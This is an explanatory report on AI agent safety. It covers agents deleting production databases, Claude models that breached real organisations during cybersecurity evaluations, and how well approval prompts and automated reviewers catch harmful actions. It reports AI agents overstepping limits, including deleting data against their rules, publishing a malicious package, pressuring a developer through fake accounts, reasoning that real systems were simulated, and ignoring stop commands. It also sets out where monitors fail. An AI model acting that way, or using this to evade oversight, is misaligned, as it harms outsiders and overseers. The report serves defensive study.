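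Older apps took much longer to separate. When a user copied an app under Replit's previous system, the copy stayed connected to the original's database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin's loss.

Separating the databases has annoyed some users. In *Go back to unified Database*, ericgurr asks how to return to one database, because the agent can no longer correct errors in live data. Another user complains in *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture* that the agent keeps acting as if development and production share a database, however often the user documents the difference. This mistake would be dangerous if the separation depended on the agent's understanding, but Replit enforces it outside the model.

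### The Swedish television edit

In October 2026, news outlets reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before broadcast. The story came from unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet, who claimed that the production company had given an agent access to the server holding the finished edit (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown.

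TV4 later blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*) and denied outright that an agent had deleted the edit (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The production company, Mastiff, had reportedly suspected an agent at first, which may explain the original story. On this evidence, the case shouldn't be counted as an accident caused by AI.

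The reported deletion of a TV show's finished edit is still a good example of work with no test stage. Somebody could delete the edit on the production server, and the backup failed. Giving people and agents copies to work on would have protected the edit from both. The raw footage survived, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but the editors have to cut the whole season again. TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

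### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A credential can be limited to certain systems or to certain actions. Crane complained that every Railway token had full power over everything, but Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed. An account token gives access to everything the user has, a workspace token to one team's area, and a project token to one project or a single environment within it. Railway also lets outside apps request particular permissions from a user. Abdelwahab conceded that the set-up page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind.

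Crane was wrong about which systems a token can reach but may have been right about which actions it allows. As Abdelwahab describes them, the first three kinds of token are limited in where they work but not in what they can do there. PocketOS presumably needed to manage domains for its live services. A token limited to the production environment would have allowed this, but it might also have let the agent delete the production volume.

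Some hosting companies also restrict actions. According to Akamai's *Delete a volume*, a token needs permission to change volumes before it can delete one. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted a volume with a token that lacked this permission. But Akamai warns that deletions cannot be undone, so a token with the permission is more dangerous there than it now is at Railway.

Making credentials expire quickly reduces the risk from forgotten ones. Suppose a firm changes its domains once a month and the job takes an hour. A token that expires after an hour works for about 0.14% of the month, so it will almost certainly be useless to an agent that finds it in an old file, whereas a permanent token would still work. But expiry doesn't restrain an agent while the token is valid, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

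Software should renew short-lived credentials automatically, because renewing them by hand is a nuisance. Railway's connection for AI tools now issues short-lived tokens after the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool may reach, and it leaves no token on the disk. The connection limits an agent to a fixed list of tools, but the agent can still misuse one of them, or bypass the connection if it finds an old token elsewhere. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed list makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

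Read-only access suits agents that answer questions about live data, such as which suppliers a firm hasn't paid. The agent can't damage the records, but it can still leak them or encounter a prompt injection in them. A read replica can lag slightly behind the live database, so the agent might report an invoice as unpaid just after someone has paid it.

### Delayed deletion

When someone deletes a volume at Railway, the company marks it for removal, keeps the data for 48 hours, and emails the owner a link that cancels the deletion. Railway's website already had this delay before the PocketOS incident, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the API had the same delay.

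The delay protects data even from an agent with a valid, powerful credential, as long as that credential can't skip it. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot told one customer in August that the window "cannot be shortened". This is a problem for a firm that wants to erase personal data immediately. The delay can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes repeating a deletion because the volume still appeared in the list. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful method.

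A 48-hour recovery window is short for a small firm. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, so a firm that closed for the weekend and missed the email would have been too late to restore it on Monday. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days.

A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect against smaller deletions. The Replit agent destroyed records inside a database that continued to exist. To recover from that kind of damage, the firm needs a backup made before the mistake.

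### Backups that survive

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of the database program Postgres, describes three layers of backup:

| Layer | What it can restore | If someone deletes the volume or project |
|---|---|---|
| Volume backup | The whole volume at a scheduled time | Lost |
| Point-in-time recovery | The database at any moment in about the last four weeks | Not safe to rely on |
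| Exported copy kept elsewhere | The database at the time of the export | Survives |

Point-in-time recovery relies on a log of every change to the database. To recover, Railway loads an older full copy and replays the log up to the moment before the mistake. It puts the result in a separate database instead of overwriting the live one, so the firm can check the recovered records before using them. This would suit a case like Replit's, but Railway warns that only exported copies survive if someone deletes the volume or the project.

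An exported copy has to be stored where an agent that can delete the original can't also delete the copy. The guide explains how to send a copy to storage every night, but its worked example creates that storage in the same Railway project as the original, so an agent with an account-wide token could probably delete both. Storage outside Railway, which the guide also mentions, is the better choice.

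Other hosting companies design their services to store backups separately from the original data. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a service that keeps backups in a vault independent of the volume, so a customer who loses the volume can restore the data to a new one.

How much work a firm loses when its data is damaged depends on how often it makes backups. If it makes one every $T$ hours and the damage happens at a random time, it loses $T/2$ hours of work on average and $T$ hours at worst. With daily backups, the average loss is 12 hours. The firm also has to notice the damage before the clean backups are deleted. Railway keeps daily volume backups for six days, so if an agent corrupts supplier records and the bookkeeper finds out ten days later, the firm has to restore a weekly or monthly backup.

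Railway recommends practising a restore, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work. The firm loads the backup into an empty database, compares the number of records with production, and notes how long the restore took and how old the backup was. A person should do this without the agent, since Railway's procedure uses the production database's password and creates the practice database on the same server.

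### Invented, masked and copied test data

The data in a test system affects both what an agent can leak and whether testing will reveal the agent's mistakes.

| Test data | Privacy | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Exposes no real person | Contains only the problems that its maker thought of |
| Masked | Hides names and numbers, but some records may remain recognisable | Keeps most real patterns |
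| Copied from production | Exposes everything to the agent | Closest to live use at first, then goes out of date |

A bookkeeper who tests an agent on invented invoices can let it work freely and share its results with anyone. But invented suppliers tend to have one name, one address and one currency, while a real supplier may have changed its name and sent two invoices with the same number, so an agent can pass every test on invented invoices and then fail on real ones.

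Masking starts with real records and replaces the sensitive parts. The replacements have to be consistent, because if "Acme Ltd" gets different false names on its invoices, payments and contracts, the records no longer match. Masking also has to cover free text, where a note such as "call Anna about her sick leave" may remain after the software has replaced the names in every name column. Weak masking can be reversed. If software replaces each eight-digit account number with the output of a publicly known formula, anyone can run all 100 million possible numbers through the formula and look for matches.

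Copying production data into a test system puts private information where people usually guard it less carefully. The copy may also contain working passwords and real email addresses, so a test of payment reminders could email actual customers. Neon's *Empowering developers with production-like snapshots* describes how the company Snaplet built a product to supply such realistic data, so developers evidently want it.

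Even real data can leave out rare cases. If one invoice in 500 is a credit note, a random sample of 300 has about a 55% chance of containing none, since $(1-1/500)^{300} \approx 0.55$. A sensible compromise for the bookkeeper is to use masked invoices from an ordinary month and add a few invented ones for unusual cases that have caused trouble before.

Replit warns users not to copy development data into a live app unless the data is safe to use there, because it may include test accounts and unfinished content.

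### A disposable copy of the database

Copying a large database for every task would be slow and expensive. Database branching avoids this by starting each branch as a reference to the database at one moment and storing only the branch's own changes, much as staging software does with files.

If the original takes up $B$ and branch $i$ has changed an amount $d_i$, then $n$ branches and the original together need

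$$B + \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \quad\text{instead of}\quad (n+1)B$$

fn2's *Forking Postgres in 300ms* describes a small system of this kind. Each preview of an app gets its own Postgres database in about 300 milliseconds, tries out its changes there, and deletes the database when the preview ends. Nine of them together used 454 MB of disk, or about 50 MB each. For a 10 GB database, nine full copies would need 90 GB, while nine branches of that size would add less than half a gigabyte.

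Branches suit agents because a failed attempt is easy to discard. If an agent reorganises a whole database and the result is bad, someone can delete the branch and start again. Agents can also work side by side on separate branches without damaging each other's data. Neon, a database company whose branches Replit used for its app history, promotes branching as a safer way to experiment.

A branch of a production database contains the production data, so it doesn't protect privacy. A firm can fix this by making one masked copy and branching from that. An agent that can create branches may also be able to delete the original database, so a person or a program outside the sandbox should create the branch and give the agent a password that works only on that branch.

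Moving results from a branch back to production is riskier than making the branch. Neon's documentation describes platforms that save a snapshot after each change an agent makes and restore an earlier one when the user asks, often straight onto the production database. Restoring a snapshot this way would also remove any orders customers had placed since it was saved. It is safer to test changes on the branch and then apply the same changes to production.

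### Who could have made the deletion impossible

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames PocketOS's decision to give an agent access to production, though Crane says the company didn't know the token allowed this. Each account has some merit, but the parties they blame could have prevented different things.

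Anthropic could have made the deletion less likely with a more careful model, but not impossible, because the model had rules against destructive actions and, by its own account, broke them.

Cursor couldn't know what a stray token permitted, but it could restrict which files its agent read and which addresses it contacted. According to a reply in *Critical incident*, a forum thread about a different deletion, Cursor's protection for outside files covers its editing tools but not terminal commands. The PocketOS agent sent its request with a terminal command. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

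Railway could have made the loss reversible for every customer, whatever agent or model they used. This was evidently feasible, since it already had the 48-hour delay on its website and extended it to the API within a week of the incident. Railway also had warning of the danger to backups. Well before the incident, in tlonny's *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, a customer who often wiped test volumes asked how to protect backups from an accidental wipe of production. Railway had already documented that wiping a volume deleted its backups, and the warning is still in its current guide.

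PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by keeping the token off any machine an agent used. Crane's complaint that Railway didn't warn about how much the token could do is fair, and Abdelwahab largely accepts it. It is a weaker excuse for the lack of a recent backup elsewhere, which PocketOS could have kept without Railway's help.

Railway is most responsible for making the deletion irreversible by default, and PocketOS for having no recent copy of its own. Lemkin had far less control in 2025 than PocketOS did, because Replit supplied the agent, the database and the connection between them. Replit could by itself have made that deletion impossible.

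## When a test environment is not sealed

A gap in a test environment is most dangerous when nobody knows about it. People who think the environment is sealed switch off safeguards that would interfere with the test, and they read the logs only afterwards, if at all. They may also tell the agent that nothing around it is real. If a bookkeeper thinks a test ledger can't send emails, for example, nobody will be watching when the agent tries to send one.

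The danger is greatest in tests of how well an AI model can attack computers. Developers usually run these before release as "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into an invented company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They leave off the filters that normally block such attacks, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The networks contain realistic details, so the model can't conclude from a realistic target that it has left the exercise. The exercises also reward persistence in getting around obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times.

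Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during these exercises. An outside company, Irregular, had built all of the exercises. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the connection open.

### What the models did

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three of the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added the fourth, which had happened in January, before the other three.

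| Model | Problem in the exercise | Harm to outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target | Took control of one outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information | Had brief doubts at one point, but otherwise treated the machine as part of the exercise |
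| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The invented company had nearly the same name as a real one | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data; one run deleted a user's account | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document named a software package that didn't exist | Published a harmful package under that name, which ran on 15 real systems, and entered one company's live database | Briefly considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was simulated |
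| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one company's system | Decided that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |

In July, Anthropic rated the Opus 4.7 incident as the most damaging. It is now most worried by Mythos 5's behaviour, although the package that the model published on PyPI, a public registry, did less harm than it might have. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but an ordinary developer could have installed it in that time. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware.

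Two of the models looked elsewhere after their targets disappeared. Opus 4.7 did so after about 1,800 failed actions against the intended target. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. As in Lee and colleagues' experiments, the agents overstepped when they had no permitted way to finish.

### How Anthropic found the incidents

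On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, which shows that even a correctly configured boundary can fail. Anthropic began its search two days later. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and identified the first three incidents within a day. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

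The search missed a batch of transcripts, the records of what a model reads, writes and does. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. By then, the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from testing and training. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but the earlier search had also looked complete, and an AI reviewer can accept another model's mistaken account of its situation.

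One in 23,500 is also a poor estimate of the risk from an open connection, because many of the models may never have tried to use theirs. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

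### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The instructions had ruled out internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped by itself.

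By September, Anthropic blamed the models as well. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it continues a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion has the same weakness.

Much of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers took the transcript of an incident, changed what the model had seen at one point, and ran the model again from there to see whether it acted differently.

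Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% as real. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic directly asked the copies a question the original often hadn't considered. But the original described 72% of the evidence as simulated, so oversight alone doesn't explain the gap.

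In a second experiment, with more worrying results, researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The model then acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. If an honest mistake fully explained its behavior, doubt should have made it more cautious. It abandoned the real registry only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

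Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When questioned at various points in the attack, it said in 89% of cases that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to be there. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access wasn't permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. An explicit ban from the operator cut the share to zero. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, the model always acknowledged that it had no permission.

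The research model stopped mostly by luck. When Anthropic reran it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If each set of ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, since $1-(1-0.055)^{10} \approx 0.43$. If its decisions are correlated, some runs might never stop.

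Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the models' internal activity. It found a few in Mythos 5 that didn't appear in the model's written reasoning, but the tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Training may explain part of Mythos 5's behaviour. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Staff found the version trained without these tasks much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, more training on such tasks reduced biased reasoning, but Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause.

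The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. This description is right about prevention, because sealing Irregular's environments would have prevented all four incidents. But sealing them would also have left the models' recklessness undiscovered, since Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed how serious it was. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty such incidents have created.

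### Replicating the behaviour

Anthropic then simulated the situation with a capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. An AI system acting as an auditor simulated the surrounding world. Researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small to rank them.

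Anthropic warns against taking these rates literally. The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. The newer models did severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that correctly recognises a simulation might behave better on the real internet, or it might make the same mistake that Mythos 5 made there.

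The improvement is hard to interpret for the same reason. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they can tell that someone is testing them.

In a related test, closer to ordinary office and software work, Anthropic gave models programming, data and system administration tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The behaviour therefore isn't limited to Mythos 5 or to security exercises.

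### The independent investigation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that made the models. In September, Anthropic announced that METR had agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. By early December, METR didn't appear to have published any findings about the incidents.

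METR's other work for Anthropic shows why the terms matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. The evaluators had much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence they found most informative. An investigation of the incidents could face similar limits. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards active.

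Irregular is investigating too. It told Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) in July that its work was still under way.

### Testing that the environment is closed

After the incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now calls for a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, with the keys for that connection kept outside the sandbox. It also calls for someone to verify this setup before every evaluation.

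A check has to cover more than the machine on which the agent starts. Let $M$ be every machine the agent can use, including any it could take over during the task, and let $A$ be the permitted destinations. The environment is closed if

$$\text{for every } m \in M \text{ and every } d \notin A:\quad m \text{ cannot connect to } d$$

The research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, so a check from its own machine would probably have found nothing wrong. Nobody can test every destination, so it is more practical to block all outgoing traffic by default and then confirm the block with a few connection attempts from each machine. The tester should first run the same attempts from a computer that is online, because a broken testing tool would also fail to connect and make the environment look sealed.

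Anthropic also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to get out. This should happen under close human supervision, with the sandbox disconnected from the internet and ideally placed inside a second one. If the model gets out, it must stop and report it. This would help find flaws that a fixed list of checks doesn't cover, although a model could still miss some.

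A small firm can use a simpler version. Before giving an agent access to a test ledger, the bookkeeper can send a message from the ledger to their own address. If it arrives, the agent could probably email suppliers too. The bookkeeper should also look for shared credentials, which can connect the test environment to production even when the network looks closed.

Invented names need checking because of what happened with Opus 4.7. Giving invented suppliers web addresses that end in `.test`, which are permanently reserved for testing, prevents an agent from finding a real company at the same address. The agent could still find one by searching for the name.

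### Stating the scope and allowing the agent to stop

None of the prompts in the four incidents stated which systems the model could attack. Anthropic now asks that every prompt list the targets, permitted actions and network limits. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open, whereas the claim becomes false and gives the agent a reason to misread what it finds.

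Stating the scope helps, but the effect can fade quickly. A reminder inserted immediately before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions stopped the model in 90% of reruns, but the same reminder inserted three turns earlier stopped it in only 40%. These reruns began after the model had already gone wrong, so a limit stated at the start might work better. But Mythos 5's run contained 1,881 actions, and a single statement may not hold for that long, so the harness could repeat the scope at intervals.

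Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable. The task has to stay solvable for the whole run. The runs in these incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the research model's target shut down after 24 hours.

Agents also need a working way to give up. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. For the invoice agent, this could be an instruction to stop and report any missing file, and a harness that accepts an unfinished job. This option takes almost no work to add, though some agents may use it to avoid difficult tasks.

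### Watching the network during the test

Before the incidents, Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. It now uses a program that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. In Anthropic's tests, the program reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents.

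Monitors that judge whether an action looks harmful did less well. One reviewed transcripts afterward and flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's run looked unusually similar to an ordinary exercise, and auto mode had instructions to allow such exercises.

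Network traffic is easier to judge. In a closed environment, any connection to an unlisted address is a fault, whatever the agent's reason for making it. Mythos 5 first reached the real internet at about action 30 and published its package around action 1,400, so a simple alarm on outgoing connections could have ended the run more than 1,300 actions earlier. The alarm has to run outside the machines that the agent can change and stop the run automatically, since nobody will monitor it continuously for 34 hours.

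### Outside partners

Anthropic and Irregular each thought the environment was closed, and Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between them. In the months before, Anthropic had put considerable work into isolating and monitoring its own agents, but it says this work did not cover evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the practices it now follows itself. These cover isolation, checks before each evaluation, written scope and live monitoring. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the partner to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

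A partner's promise that its test environment is closed is weaker than a check, because Irregular would presumably have made that promise in good faith. A company that hires a partner to run its tests can ask for the results of the latest connection check and repeat the check from inside the partner's environment. The partner can also search its old records, as METR (2026) did with its own evaluations. METR's first scan, reported in August, found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

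## What human checking catches and misses

A test environment gives the bookkeeper time to find the agent's mistakes before they reach the real accounts. The number found depends mostly on when the bookkeeper checks and what the software shows.

### Three chances to check

The bookkeeper can approve each action before the agent takes it, review the finished work before releasing it, or watch the agent and stop it when something looks wrong.

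| Check | What the bookkeeper sees | What they need to know | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One request, such as `python3 tidy.py` | What the command will do on this computer | The harm is inside the script, or the request is one of a hundred |
| Reviewing the result | Changed files and new ledger entries | What correct accounts look like | The agent has already sent something out |
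| Interrupting | A stream of actions and messages | What the agent should be doing at this point | The harm takes only seconds |

A bookkeeper can recognise correct accounts but probably can't read a shell command, so reviewing the agent's finished work suits them best. That review comes too late to stop a password leak, so somebody has to prevent the leak beforehand.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

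Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

Neither figure proves that users are careless. Suppose a share $h$ of requests is harmful, and a user refuses a share $c$ of the harmful requests and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The user then approves this share of all requests:

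$$1 - hc - (1-h)f$$

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer never refuses a harmless one, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, while someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100%. This difference is too small for anyone to work out $c$, the share of harmful requests the reviewer refuses, from the approval rate.

Measuring $c$ requires planting harmful requests. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

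That fall is the best evidence of fatigue, but it may partly reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The overall rate may also be lower than in real work, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts when it published the result.

Users' settings also suggest that many people are tired of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules cover every Python script, which is close to approving everything. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of misused files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the harness approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt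 gave the user too little information, with some reports in both groups.

People do read some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though many of those rejections are probably about preference more than danger. Researchers know little about how developers decide on individual requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines those decisions, found no earlier study of them.

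People seem to do better when a prompt describes the consequence in plain words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions on a day of travel. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was away. The 34 people who judged every action separately blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

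This test was easier than Anthropic's, because it had only 18 prompts and more than a third of them involved overreach. Some of the approvals may also not have been mistakes. In this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, while 35% let it read private messages.

Another group in Yan's study set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Such rules save attention only when users choose "allow" or "never", but this group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved two-thirds of the overreach that reached them and blocked only about 40% of all overreach.

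### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic measured an 84% fall in prompts after adding a sandbox to Claude Code, and this drop should also reduce fatigue. A session that used to produce 100 prompts would now produce 16, well short of the fiftieth, after which Anthropic's testers caught so little. The remaining prompts matter more because they often concern something outside the boundary, such as rerunning a blocked command without the sandbox.

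Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often partway through a task. This saves them from judging every harmless step, though they have to notice when the agent is going wrong, which gets harder as agents write longer commands and work in teams.

Some accidents happen too fast for a person to interrupt. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the script that followed Windows junctions into a live project finished in 103 seconds. Telling an agent to stop also works only if it obeys. Yan describes an agent that a safety researcher had told to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to. A stop button should therefore shut down the agent's programs from outside rather than send the agent a message.

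Watching an agent can help with slower problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used websites with manipulative designs. They did half the tasks alone. For the other half, they watched a recording of an agent at work, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with its actions. They avoided harmful pre-selected settings 33% of the time when working alone and 80% of the time when overseeing the agent. For trick questions, avoidance rose from 45% to 82%.

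But it fell from 40% to 25% on a site that misled users into thinking they had to register. People tended to follow the agent's path and notice less of the page around it. Each figure comes from only about 11 people. The agent was also good at avoiding some of these designs on its own, so human attention doesn't explain all of the improvement.

### Automatic reviewers

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, checks most actions. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

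Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the reviewer checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits the agent makes to project files with its editing tools. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the reviewer unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

The reviewer first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict and errs towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it considers it again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second verdict is final. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the material the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring the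 user back in.

Codex's auto-review covers less, because OpenAI applies it only to actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as contacting a blocked website or writing outside the folder. The reviewer checks for leaks, credential searches, destructive actions and lasting damage to security. If the reviewer fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't run.

Neither reviewer is certain to stop an agent from overwriting a good spreadsheet in its own working folder. Codex's reviewer would never see the edit, and auto mode lets the agent's editing tools change project files without review, so whoever checks the result has to find the damage.

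Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 20 are overeager. At those rates, the expected numbers are:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 16.6 | 3.4 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 39.9 | 9,940.1 | 9,980 |
| All actions | 56.5 | 9,943.5 | 10,000 |

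Only about 29% of the blocks are justified, because harmless actions are so much more common than overeager ones. Investigating every block is still far less work than answering 10,000 prompts. Among the actions that go ahead, about one in 2,900 is overeager, down from one in 500. If the misses are independent, the chance that the reviewer catches all 20 overeager actions is only $0.83^{20}$, or about 2%, so the company should expect some to get through.

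The quick first verdict would miss about 1.3 of the 20 overeager actions but block about 850 harmless ones. Anthropic therefore accepts about two more misses to avoid roughly 800 false alarms. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from a sample of only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the saved history.

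In Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that it allowed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. A careful reviewer would probably add more than these testers did, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who really checks every action.

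Among real-use sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, auto mode also had a lower rate of serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested (2.4%, compared with 6.3% for manual approval). This is weaker evidence, because people who choose different modes may also do different work.

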